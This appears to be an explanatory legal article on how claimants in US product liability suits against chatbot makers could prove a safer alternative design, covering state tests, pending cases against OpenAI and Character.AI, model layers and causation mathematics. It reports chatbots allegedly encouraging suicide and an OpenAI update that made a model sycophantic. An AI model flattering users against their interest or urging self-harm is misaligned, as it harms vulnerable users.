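# Proving that a safer alternative design existed for a language model's behavior

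## What a claimant must prove about a product's design

American product liability law lets people injured by a product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. Many claimants argue that the maker chose a dangerous design for the whole product line when it could have chosen a safer one. In much of the country, the claimant must support that argument with a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a different one, available at the time of sale, that would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. For a power saw, the alternative might be a blade guard, which an engineer can draw, price and install.

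Since October 2024, families have brought claims of this kind against the makers of chatbots, programs that hold written conversations with their users. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical system that has learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples. Most of the families allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, fed a delusion or contributed to an act of violence. Nobody at the company wrote the offending sentences in advance, and no single line of code produced them. This makes it much harder to say what a different design would look like, or to show that it would have behaved better. What the claimant must prove varies with state law.

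### Design defects and neighboring claims

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own plan. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker is liable for that bottle even if it ran its factory carefully. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a risk that users would not have noticed themselves. The claimant has to describe a better warning, which is usually easier than describing a better product.

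Complaints about a chatbot's answers fit the design category best. Everyone who uses a given version gets the same weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so there is normally no flaw in one particular copy to look for. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question well one day and terribly the next, but that randomness is also part of the design because the maker chose it and included it in every copy.

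Negligence is an older and much wider claim. It covers anyone who fails to take reasonable care, whether or not a product is involved. The evidence is about the company's conduct, such as what it tested, knew and ignored, whereas in a design claim the jury looks at the product as sold. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, though. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) argues that American courts spent some thirty years judging designs by a standard of fault while calling it strict liability, which means liability without fault.

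### The rule in section 2(b)

Twerski and Henderson had a stake in that argument because they drafted the rule that brought it into the open, section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, published the Restatement in 1998. A Restatement summarizes the law and binds a court only if that court adopts it. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe."

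The drafters took the substance from a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is unreasonable when B < P × L. In a design case the thing to look at is the change that the alternative would make. If P₀ is the probability of harm with the design as sold, P₁ is the probability with the alternative, and the loss is the same size either way, the omission is unreasonable when

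B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

B includes the maker's expenses and any usefulness the product would lose. No jury does this arithmetic with real numbers, but the formula shows what kinds of evidence matter. It also shows that a claimant who proves only that P₀ was high has proved half of what is needed.

Lawyers call this weighing the *risk-utility test*. A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually as judged against an alternative. Many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and Twerski and Henderson write that they did not want to go down as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability." They therefore kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself and put them in the comments.

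Under the competing *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The test comes from the previous Restatement, of 1965, whose drafters were thinking mainly of products that break or malfunction. Twerski and Henderson dislike it because a claimant can in principle win without naming any alternative design. They argue that the outcome comes close to "the jury's whim" when a product works as intended and still hurts someone, because jurors can judge what people expect of it only from their own experience.

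### The parts of a reasonable alternative

An alternative design must be safer overall, not just for the claimant. According to the Institute's comments on section 2(b), a design that would have spared the claimant is not enough if it would also have introduced other dangers as great or greater. For example, a chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide might have prevented one death but cut off many people who were using it to talk themselves into calling a doctor. A claimant who proposes this design needs some evidence of how it would affect those other users.

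The alternative design must also have been technically possible and affordable when the product was sold. Courts use the phrase *state of the art* for the safety knowledge and technology available then. Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that nobody had at the time of sale. A small minority do, but even those courts weigh risk against utility.

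The date for judging a car's design is easy to set because the car leaves the factory once. But a company that hosts a chatbot on its own computers deploys it continuously and updates it at various points, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The sensible date is probably that of the harmful conversation, or of the version then running, but no court appears to have settled this. Using the date of the conversation would let a claimant rely on everything the field had learned since launch, and the company could not argue, as a car maker can, that the product was already out of its hands.

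The alternative must leave the product useful. The drafters distinguished between two tests, which Twerski and Henderson call marginal and aggregate analysis. Under marginal analysis, a court asks whether the maker could have sold a safer, cost-effective version of the same category of product. Under aggregate analysis, it would ask whether the whole category does more harm than good. They write that American courts have never imposed liability under aggregate analysis, so a claimant cannot simply argue that companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or lover, should not exist. The Institute's comments allow a narrow exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, which have low social value and a high degree of danger, but few people would describe a general-purpose assistant that way.

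Much then depends on how one describes the product category. A companion chatbot that refuses to say it loves the user could be considered a safer version of the product or a different product. The maker will say that people pay for the affection. The claimant will say that people pay for company, which a program can provide without pretending to be in love. Courts have faced the same dispute over older products, and there is no formula for resolving it.

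Last, the alternative must have been likely to prevent or reduce this particular injury. Ramakrishnan uses the scholars' name for the underlying requirement, "tortious-aspect causation", which means that the feature that made the product or the conduct unreasonably risky must have caused the injury. An engineer can often calculate what a stronger bracket would have done in a crash at a known speed. The effect of a different reply in a conversation is harder to predict, because each message depends on the one before it, and a single change might have altered the rest of the conversation and what the user did afterward. Some claimants will have good evidence that the model would have answered differently but very little evidence of what the user would then have done.

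### Whether the claimant has to build it

Section 2(b) does not require a working prototype. The Institute's comments allow a claimant to rely on a qualified expert who has not built one, if the testimony reasonably supports the conclusion that the maker could have adopted the design in practice at the time of sale. The Supreme Court of Texas took the same view in *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), a case about a pickup truck that rolled backward. The owner's family did not have to build and test a transmission to prove that a safer one was possible.

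That rule developed around machines that were very expensive to build, and it fits language models unevenly. Anyone with access to the right system can change a chatbot's written instructions and rerun the conversation in an afternoon, so a judge may well question an expert who proposes such a change without having tried it. Retraining a large model is much harder, so a claimant who proposes it is in the position of the Sanchez family, and an untested argument may have to be enough.

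### Where the alternative is an element and where it is a factor

A claimant must prove every element of a claim or lose, while a factor is one of several considerations that the jury may weigh as it likes. A chatbot case can therefore reach a jury without evidence of a safer alternative design if that design is a factor, but not if it is an element.

| Jurisdiction | Test | Role of the alternative | Burden |
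|---|---|---|---|
| States that follow section 2(b) | Risk-utility | Element | Claimant proves the alternative |
| Texas | Risk-utility, with a definition in statute | Element | Claimant proves the alternative |
| California, first route | Consumer expectations | Not needed | Claimant proves that the product fell short of what users expect |
| California, second route | Risk-utility | Factor | Claimant proves that the design caused harm; maker proves that benefits outweigh risks |
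| Florida | Consumer expectations | Optional evidence | Claimant proves that the product was unreasonably dangerous |

Scholars disagree about how many states belong in the top row. Twerski and Henderson reviewed decisions from the ten years after 1998 and concluded that requiring an alternative is the strong majority rule for what they call classic design cases, where the product did not malfunction. They put the remaining states into smaller groups: those that weigh risk and utility without insisting on an alternative, those with a two-part test, and a few that use consumer expectations alone. They write that in the "overwhelming majority" of jurisdictions, a design claim gets to a jury only with plausible proof of an alternative. Sharkey, writing fifteen years later, reports that courts have not widely adopted the test, which she calls especially demanding, though most use some form of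 risk-utility analysis.

They differ partly because Sharkey looks at the formal rule, while Twerski and Henderson look at which cases survive, whatever courts tell juries. When a court speaks of consumer expectations, Twerski and Henderson suspect that it means *reasonable* expectations, and so is weighing risk and utility, or that it is dealing with a product that malfunctioned, or that in practice it lets only claimants who can show an alternative design proceed. That may be a fair description of what judges do. But Twerski and Henderson are also defending their own earlier position, which they say on the second page they "got right the first time," and their reading can count a state that has expressly refused the requirement as one that follows it.

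In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), a case about vibrating hand tools, the Supreme Court of Connecticut reviewed the same body of law and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that most jurisdictions did not absolutely require claimants to prove a safer alternative design, and it declined to impose such a requirement itself for two reasons. Claimants would have to hire experts even where ordinary jurors could see the defect for themselves, and some products might be unreasonably dangerous although no safer version exists. Both reasons have some force for a chatbot that urges a child toward suicide. Jurors do not need an expert to see that something has gone wrong, though they may well need one to explain what the design should have included.

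In Texas, a claimant who cannot describe a safer design for a chatbot has no design defect case. Section 82.005 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code, enacted in 1993, requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The alternative must be one that would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it without substantially impairing the product's utility. It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using knowledge that existed or was reasonably achievable.

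By contrast, the Florida Supreme Court refused to adopt section 2(b) in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), a case about asbestos in construction materials, and kept the consumer expectations test. The court thought section 2(b) would put a heavier burden on injured people than strict liability should, and it pointed out that makers help create consumers' expectations through their marketing. Claimants in Florida may still offer an alternative design as evidence that a product was unreasonably dangerous, but they can win without one.

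California has both tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which concerned a man injured at work by a high-lift loader, the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can prove a defect under either one. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The current jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reprints, has jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and that design's cost and disadvantages. The claimant does not have to prove any of these five standard factors, three of which concern the alternative design.

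The same court limited the first route in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had hurt her ankles when a wheel of her Camaro came loose in a collision and crushed the floor beneath her feet. The court held that claimants can rely on consumer expectations only when people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and that people don't know this about a car's frame in a particular collision. It is an open question whether a chatbot meets that condition. Claimants will argue that everybody expects a homework helper not to coach a teenager in self-harm. Developers will answer that the balance between refusing too much and too little is as technical as the behavior of a car's frame in a collision.

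A Californian claimant still has reason to present evidence about alternatives. The burden shifts only after the claimant proves that the *design* was a substantial factor in the harm, and proving that a chatbot was involved in a death is not enough. To prove that some feature of the design was a substantial factor, the claimant will usually want to show what happens without that feature, which is already most of an alternative design. A lawyer who left feasibility and cost entirely to the other side's experts would also be taking a large risk.

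### Threshold disputes and the state of the litigation

A developer can try to end a design claim before any of this comes up by raising one of three defenses. The first is that a chatbot is a service, which would put it outside product liability. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and in the social media cases of 2023 a federal court in California treated some platform features as products, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. The second defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge rejected this defense again in the social media cases in November 2025, and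 it looks even weaker where the company's own system wrote the words. The third defense is the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Futurism, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," but she ruled at an early stage and left the point open. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law for *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even if a chatbot's output is speech, it does not automatically get constitutional protection.

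In *Garcia*, a widely cited case, a mother sued in federal court in Florida after her teenage son, who had been talking to characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle the case, along with four related cases.

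That limit affects which alternatives are worth proposing. An age check, a cap on session length or a referral to a crisis line changes how the app works. If a claimant proposes that the chatbot express different opinions about death, the defendant can reply that the claimant is objecting to ideas. A suit now in San Francisco may test this distinction. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

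*Garcia* offers little guidance on alternative designs. Judge Conway was deciding whether the complaint stated a claim, assuming its facts were true, so nobody had to prove anything. The case also arose in Florida, where after *Aubin* the mother would not have needed to prove a safer alternative design even at trial.

The largest group of cases is in California. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his son's suicide. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the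 court to expect 50 suits or more, up from about two dozen. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the coordinated proceeding included 33 suits by December 1.

The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that several features of ChatGPT are defective: a persistent memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, heightened *sycophancy* (a tendency to agree with or flatter users even against accuracy or their own interest), pressure on users to keep the conversation going, and availability at every hour. Each complaint implies an alternative, but the alternatives are very different in kind. Switching off memory is easy to describe, whereas "less sycophantic" describes a result, and someone still has to explain how the company could have achieved it.

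Other suits are continuing outside that proceeding. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His decision concerned overlapping proceedings rather than design. In Florida, a widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

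Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with large passages in common. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge in the eight October suits as unfounded claims of safety, and the second as the collection of children's data. A charge like the first depends on what a company told the public and whether it was true. A state could win on it without describing a safer design, so these suits may produce useful documents but not resolve whether a safer alternative existed.

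No known ruling had addressed the merits of an alternative design for a language model by early December 2026. The closest is a March 2026 verdict, described in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features it found harmful to young users.

### Sharkey and Ramakrishnan on whether design is the right question

Sharkey wants courts to treat AI as a product, partly for reasons of evidence. She argues that a product claim focuses on defects in the product rather than on "the often-opaque practices of AI developers." She also expects the threat of lawsuits to produce new information. Drug makers keep studying their drugs after approval partly because patients can sue, and courts need those findings to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits. In her view, AI developers must likewise keep testing their models after release.

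Ramakrishnan would rather build on negligence, and his main objection concerns the alternative design. He accepts that some of what shapes a chatbot is design in the ordinary sense, such as the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages. If the developer uses it to tell the model to put great weight on pleasing people, a claimant can point to that instruction and propose another. But the central step in making a model is an automated process of trial and error, and he writes that the resulting weights are "discovered rather than designed." If the system prompt was faultless but the model had a hidden tendency that better testing would have caught, he thinks asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" is at best a roundabout way of asking how much testing the company should have done.

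He adds cases in which the missing safeguard was never part of the product. If a company had too few people reading flagged conversations, a claimant can argue that the staffing was careless, but it is hard to argue that it was a defect in the model. The same may be true if the company lacked a separate monitoring model for its own use. In a negligence claim, a jury could consider the model, the staffing and the monitoring together.

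The point about staffing seems right, and it would cause problems under a statute like Texas's. The point about weights is less convincing. Although developers do not pick the weights, they choose the data, the training goals and when to stop, and they could have chosen differently. Drug makers also learn by trial what their molecules do, and courts hear design claims about drugs, though under special rules. Ramakrishnan quotes Sharkey's reply that a claimant can cite choices such as how the developer cleaned its data or tested the model. He agrees, but worries that treating the model as a product will distort how jurors understand those choices.

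A claimant who sued for negligence instead would still have to prove an alternative. If the claim is that the company tested too little, the claimant must show that more testing would have led the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and so changed what the user encountered. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this difficulty and answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. They may do so here. He also notes that California courts resist finding that a company negligently designed a product whose design was not defective, so a claimant who loses the design claim may lose the negligence claim too.

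His boldest proposal is for the worst cases, where a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a minor to commit suicide. He would let the jury find a lack of care from the behavior alone, without expert testimony or an account of what the company should have done. He argues that courts should adopt this rule. Until they do, claimants can get some help from his research, which found no case in which a developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. They can still argue that a particular alternative would have been too costly or would not have worked, but this defense makes it awkward for them to argue that no alternative existed.

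## Which design choices shape a model's behavior, and what must be measured

A chatbot's responses depend on many earlier design decisions. The developer makes some of them months before release and can revise others within hours. A claimant who proposes a safer design has to choose which decisions to change, because the time, cost and side effects of a change depend on which part of the system it alters.

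### The layers of a chatbot

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that developers filter this text with automated tools because nobody could check it all by hand, and that one popular collection included a website that encouraged self-harm. An alternative design could leave such sites out, but the developer would have to train the model again from the beginning. The benefit is also uncertain, because a model can produce harmful text without having learned it from any single harmful document (Henderson et al., 2023).

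*Post-training* comes next and shapes how the model answers, refuses and speaks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One alternative would have been to give the ratings less weight.

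Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A rule has no effect until somebody trains the model on it, puts it in a prompt or tests for it. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic April update. So a claimant who proposes a better rule also has to say how the developer would have enforced it.

In the system prompt for the April update, OpenAI told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference," according to the excerpt Willison (2025) published. He blamed that prompt for the sycophancy. OpenAI's longer account puts more weight on training, and the company began replacing the whole model the day after it rewrote the prompt. A complaint that challenged only the prompt would probably have addressed only part of the cause.

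Sampling settings control how random a model's answers are. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the main setting, temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and one near zero concentrates it on the most likely token. Lowering the temperature would remove some rare, strange answers, but if the harmful answer is also the most likely one, the chatbot would then give it nearly every time.

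A *safety classifier* is a separate model that scores messages for danger and can trigger a block or referral. A developer could make it block at a lower score, or have it read the whole conversation instead of the latest message. The product also includes conventional software, such as memory, session limits and age checks. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An obvious alternative is therefore to leave memory off unless the user turns it on.

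| Layer | Example of an alternative | Who can change it | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Leave out sites that encourage self-harm | Model developer | Months; the most expensive change |
| Post-training | Give users' ratings less weight | Model developer, sometimes an outside company | Weeks to months; often part of a planned update |
| Written rules | Rank a user's safety above agreement | Model developer | Days to write; enforcement costs extra |
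| System prompt | Delete an instruction to match the user's tone | Model developer or app maker | Hours, plus testing |
| Sampling settings | Lower the temperature | Model developer, often the app maker | Minutes, plus testing |
| Safety classifier | Score the whole conversation | Model developer or app maker | Days for a new threshold, longer for a new classifier |
| Product features | Memory off by default, a session limit, an age check | App maker | Days to months; age checks may also turn away adults |

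Which company can change a design choice can affect who is worth suing. Many apps run on a model that another company built. Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that an outside company that trains a model further reshapes its behavior and risks, and that the law wrongly treats this as ordinary use. An app maker that only rents a model can rewrite the prompt or limit sessions, but it can't redo the original training. A claimant who sues only the app maker needs an alternative that the app maker could have adopted, which might include renting a different model.

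Claimants have another reason to focus on features after *Garcia*, where the judge separated defects in the app from the ideas it expressed. The defense-side blogger Bexis (2025) describes a "defect-specific" approach that a federal court in California took in the social media litigation, examining one function at a time. That approach works well for a session limit but badly for post-training, where one change to the reward can alter the answers to thousands of unrelated questions.

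### Turning a bad answer into a design claim

The complaint that "the model should not have said that," like "less sycophantic," describes a result without specifying a design. Developers can make a bad answer less likely in different ways at each layer of a chatbot, and a jury can't weigh the drawbacks of an alternative until it knows which one the claimant means.

According to the National Law Review, developers are likely to argue that the usual analysis doesn't fit because nobody can link a particular output to "specific, pinpointable programming." This is true of single sentences, but an expert can still change one layer, leave the others alone and count how often the bad answers appear. Drug trials can show in the same way that a drug causes a side effect before anyone understands how.

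Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) makes a related case for suing over what a designer allowed its system to say instead of what the system said. The post discusses a suit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026, seeking $10.3 million. A woman who had settled a disability claim showed ChatGPT her lawyer's letters, fired him and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. The post argues that a ruling on what ChatGPT said would invite a lawsuit over every conversation, whereas a ruling on OpenAI's controls would apply to all users.

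The distinction is useful, but the post's own alternative is less specific than it looks. It proposes "deterministic guardrails" that refuse to give legal conclusions tailored to a user's situation, and dates this design to 2012. The system would have to recognize a tailored legal conclusion even when a user phrases the question in an unexpected way. In practice, this would take a classifier, which makes mistakes, and a court would need to know its error rate. The existence of the idea in 2012 doesn't show that anyone could have built a working version.

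A usable claim specifies both an alternative design and a defect. The alternative is a specific change, such as the same chatbot with memory off and everything else unchanged. The defect is a *failure rate*, the share of sampled answers in a stated situation that show the harmful behavior. One harmful answer proves only that the rate is above zero, and the alternative's rate will rarely be zero either, since Henderson and colleagues note that these models seldom come with any theoretical guarantee of safe output. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, likewise argues that an AI system that causes harm has not necessarily malfunctioned. A failure rate counts against the design if a feasible change would have lowered it.

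The two sides will disagree about which situations to test, because the choice can change the failure rate enormously. If a chatbot responds dangerously to 2% of messages from users who have mentioned suicide, and those messages are one in a thousand of all it receives, the developer can count only those failures and truthfully report a rate of 0.002% across all messages. The claimant may want to test only the messages in her own case, but a change that fixes one transcript may not prevent failures in others. A sensible test covers a class of situations that a safety team could have written down beforehand, such as long conversations in which a user who appears to be a minor has already mentioned suicide. The testers also need a written standard for what counts as a failure, because otherwise the graders' own judgments would decide the case.

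### Finding the version that the user had

Each failure rate applies to only one version of the system. A *model snapshot* is one fixed version of a model's weights, as served on a given date. If a service is continually updated, the date alone may not identify the snapshot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. It also tests new candidates on a small number of users, so two people may get different models on the same day.

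OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day during that period could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with a revised prompt, and the old one again. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the update, so users would have had little way of knowing which version they were talking to.

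An expert can't tell from a dated transcript alone what to test. The expert also needs the company's records of the model snapshot behind each message, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the classifier thresholds and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user. This is harder when the alleged harm built up over months, because the user may have become dependent on one version and received the worst answers from another, and an alternative that was available by the end may not have existed at the start. The claimant would do best to tie each allegation to the version that produced the relevant messages.

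### How many failures the alternative would have prevented

A lower failure rate shows that the alternative was safer in general. The claimant must also show that the alternative would probably have made a difference in one particular conversation, which is mathematically harder to show than most people would guess.

Suppose that a chatbot fails on 2% of risky turns, a turn being one message and its answer. Suppose also that a user has 50 such turns in a conversation, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure is

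1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 63.6%.

An alternative that fails on 1% of turns brings this down to 39.5%, and one that fails on 0.5% brings it down to 22.2%.

Now assume that the alternative fails only in conversations where the original fails too. Out of 1,000 conversations, the original fails in 636. An alternative with half the failure rate per turn fails in 395 of those, so it would have averted 241 failures, or 38%. A claimant whose conversation was among the 636 can't say that this alternative would more likely than not have spared her. An alternative with a quarter of the original rate would have averted 65%, which is enough. For the share averted to exceed 50%, the rate per turn would have to fall from 2% to below about 0.76%.

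The difference between risk per turn and risk over a whole conversation could easily mislead a court. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, report that courts have often looked for a doubling of risk before holding a defendant responsible. The original design fails twice as often per turn as the alternative. But over the whole conversation, its risk of failing at least once is only 1.6 times as high, because even the alternative often fails at least once in 50 turns.

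Both assumptions need testing. Tian and Pearl call the one about overlapping failures monotonicity, and they prove that without it the 38% is only a minimum. Write F₀ for the share of conversations in which the original fails and F₁ for the share in which the alternative fails. If the alternative is safer and nothing else distinguishes the users of the two designs, the probability that it would have averted a given failure lies between

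(F₀ − F₁) / F₀ and the smaller of 1 and (1 − F₁) / F₀.

The upper limit assumes that the two designs fail in the same conversations as rarely as possible. The original fails in 636 of the 1,000 conversations and succeeds in 364. If the alternative fails in all 364 of the conversations where the original succeeds, only 31 of its 395 failures overlap with the original's. The alternative would then have averted 605 of the original's 636 failures, or 95%.

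| Alternative's failure rate per turn | Conversations with at least one failure | Original's failures averted, with monotonicity | Original's failures averted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 38% | 38% to 95% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 65% | 65% to 100% |

Without monotonicity, the rates alone can't settle whether halving the rate would have made the difference. The claimant has the burden of proof, so she needs more than the rates. If her alternative cuts the rate to a quarter, the rates are enough, because even the minimum probability that it would have made the difference is above half.

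Knowing how the system works can narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains for causal problems generally. A classifier that only blocks answers comes close to satisfying monotonicity because it adds no harmful answers of its own, although a mistaken block could make the rest of a conversation worse. Monotonicity is hard to defend for a retrained model, which gives different answers everywhere and could fail in conversations that the original handled well.

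Chatzi and colleagues show that there is no single answer to what the alternative would have said in the actual conversation unless someone specifies how the sampler's randomness would have carried over. Different accounts of that randomness can all match the model's observed probabilities and still give different answers. The paper uses a formula with a property called counterfactual stability, under which the sampler keeps its original token unless the change raises another token's probability relative to the original's. If it picked A when A had a 60% chance and B had 40%, it still picks A when the chances become 70% and 30%.

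When the choice is between one safe token and one harmful one, this property amounts to monotonicity, meaning that a design that makes the harmful token less likely never produces it where the original produced the safe one. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole answer, because one different token changes the odds for everything after it. Chatzi and colleagues add that the property can fail under common settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Their method also requires the sampler's recorded random state, although *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers compatible randomness from the finished text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies a similar technique to student writing. An expert could use these methods but would have to defend the formula as an assumption, since opposing counsel would surely challenge it.

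Independence between turns is also doubtful. The model reads the conversation so far before each answer, including its own earlier replies, so failures probably cluster. Suppose they occur in only a tenth of conversations, but on 20% of the turns there, for an average of 2% per turn. If an alternative design halves the failure rate within those conversations, over 99% of them will still contain at least one failure in 50 turns. Another design with the same average rate might keep half of those conversations free of failures altogether. Testers who report only the average per turn can't tell these two designs apart. They need to run whole conversations and report how many contain a failure, and how many failures each one contains.

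It also matters who was in the test. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented figures for a lawsuit over a death after taking a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 in 1,000 people given the drug die, against 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among its users. But among people who decide for themselves whether to take it, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users do. Together, these figures imply that every person who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, because the terminally ill patients had avoided it. Something similar could happen with a feature that users choose, such as memory or a romantic persona. A company's trial on randomly selected users might find a tiny average effect, which would be weak evidence of how the feature affects the people who sought it out.

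### From the answer to the injury

Everything so far concerns the chatbot's output. Suppose that an alternative had a 65% chance of preventing the harmful answers and that, without those answers, the user would have had a 70% chance of avoiding the injury. The chance that the alternative would have prevented the injury is then 0.65 × 0.70, or about 46%. The user's chance of avoiding the injury would have to exceed 77% to bring the result above half. That figure has to come from the user's history, people who knew the user, and any evidence in the messages of the user's state of mind, because no test of a chatbot can supply it. Tian and Pearl warn that their basic measures are too crude for chains of several stages.

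Courts won't necessarily use this calculation. A California jury has more latitude in deciding whether a design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. In Texas, halving the failure rate might meet the statute's requirement that the alternative significantly reduce the risk, yet still not prove that the defect produced the injury. Counting conversations with at least one failure may also be the wrong measure if the harm came from steady encouragement, because half as many bad answers could have made a real difference even if some remained.

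The choice of layer also affects this step. An age check that kept a 13-year-old off the app would have prevented the whole conversation, so the parties have little need to guess what a modified model would have said. They would instead argue about whether the check would have worked and whether the child would have gone to another chatbot.

### When the alternative becomes a different product

A larger design change tends to make causation easier to prove, but it also helps the developer argue that the claimant is describing a different product. In the Fifth Circuit's *Theriot v. Danek Medical, Inc.* (1999), a man blamed his back pain on screws surgically placed in his spine. He proposed neck braces, or implants with hooks or wires, as alternatives under Louisiana's statute. The court held that this challenged his doctor's choice of treatment and identified no specific fault in the screws.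 Bexis (2023) traces the same reasoning through later drug and device cases, including a Texas appellate decision that refused to allow a "categorical attack" on a product.

In *Hosford v. BRK Brands, Inc* (2016), the claimant said that the family's smoke alarms responded badly to smoldering fires, and proposed an alarm with a second kind of sensor as a safer alternative. BRK already made one, at a significantly higher cost, according to Mondaq's *Alabama Supreme Court Articulates Strict Interpretation of Alternative Design Requirement*, but the Alabama Supreme Court called it a different product. On that reasoning, a developer might argue that its own stricter version for teenagers is not an alternative design for its general chatbot. The argument would be weaker if both versions cost the same and did the same jobs.

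Other courts have been more generous. Law Street Media reports that Judge Barbier, in a case over bone cement, accepted a less viscous cement as an alternative because the two were the same type of product with different characteristics. Schwartz and Silverman (2016), writing from the defense side, argue that a hard-top car is not an alternative to a convertible, even if it is safer, because the buyer wanted the open roof. Lowering a temperature setting or a classifier threshold leaves the buyer with the same kind of chatbot, but replacing free conversation with a menu of approved answers gives them a different kind of product.

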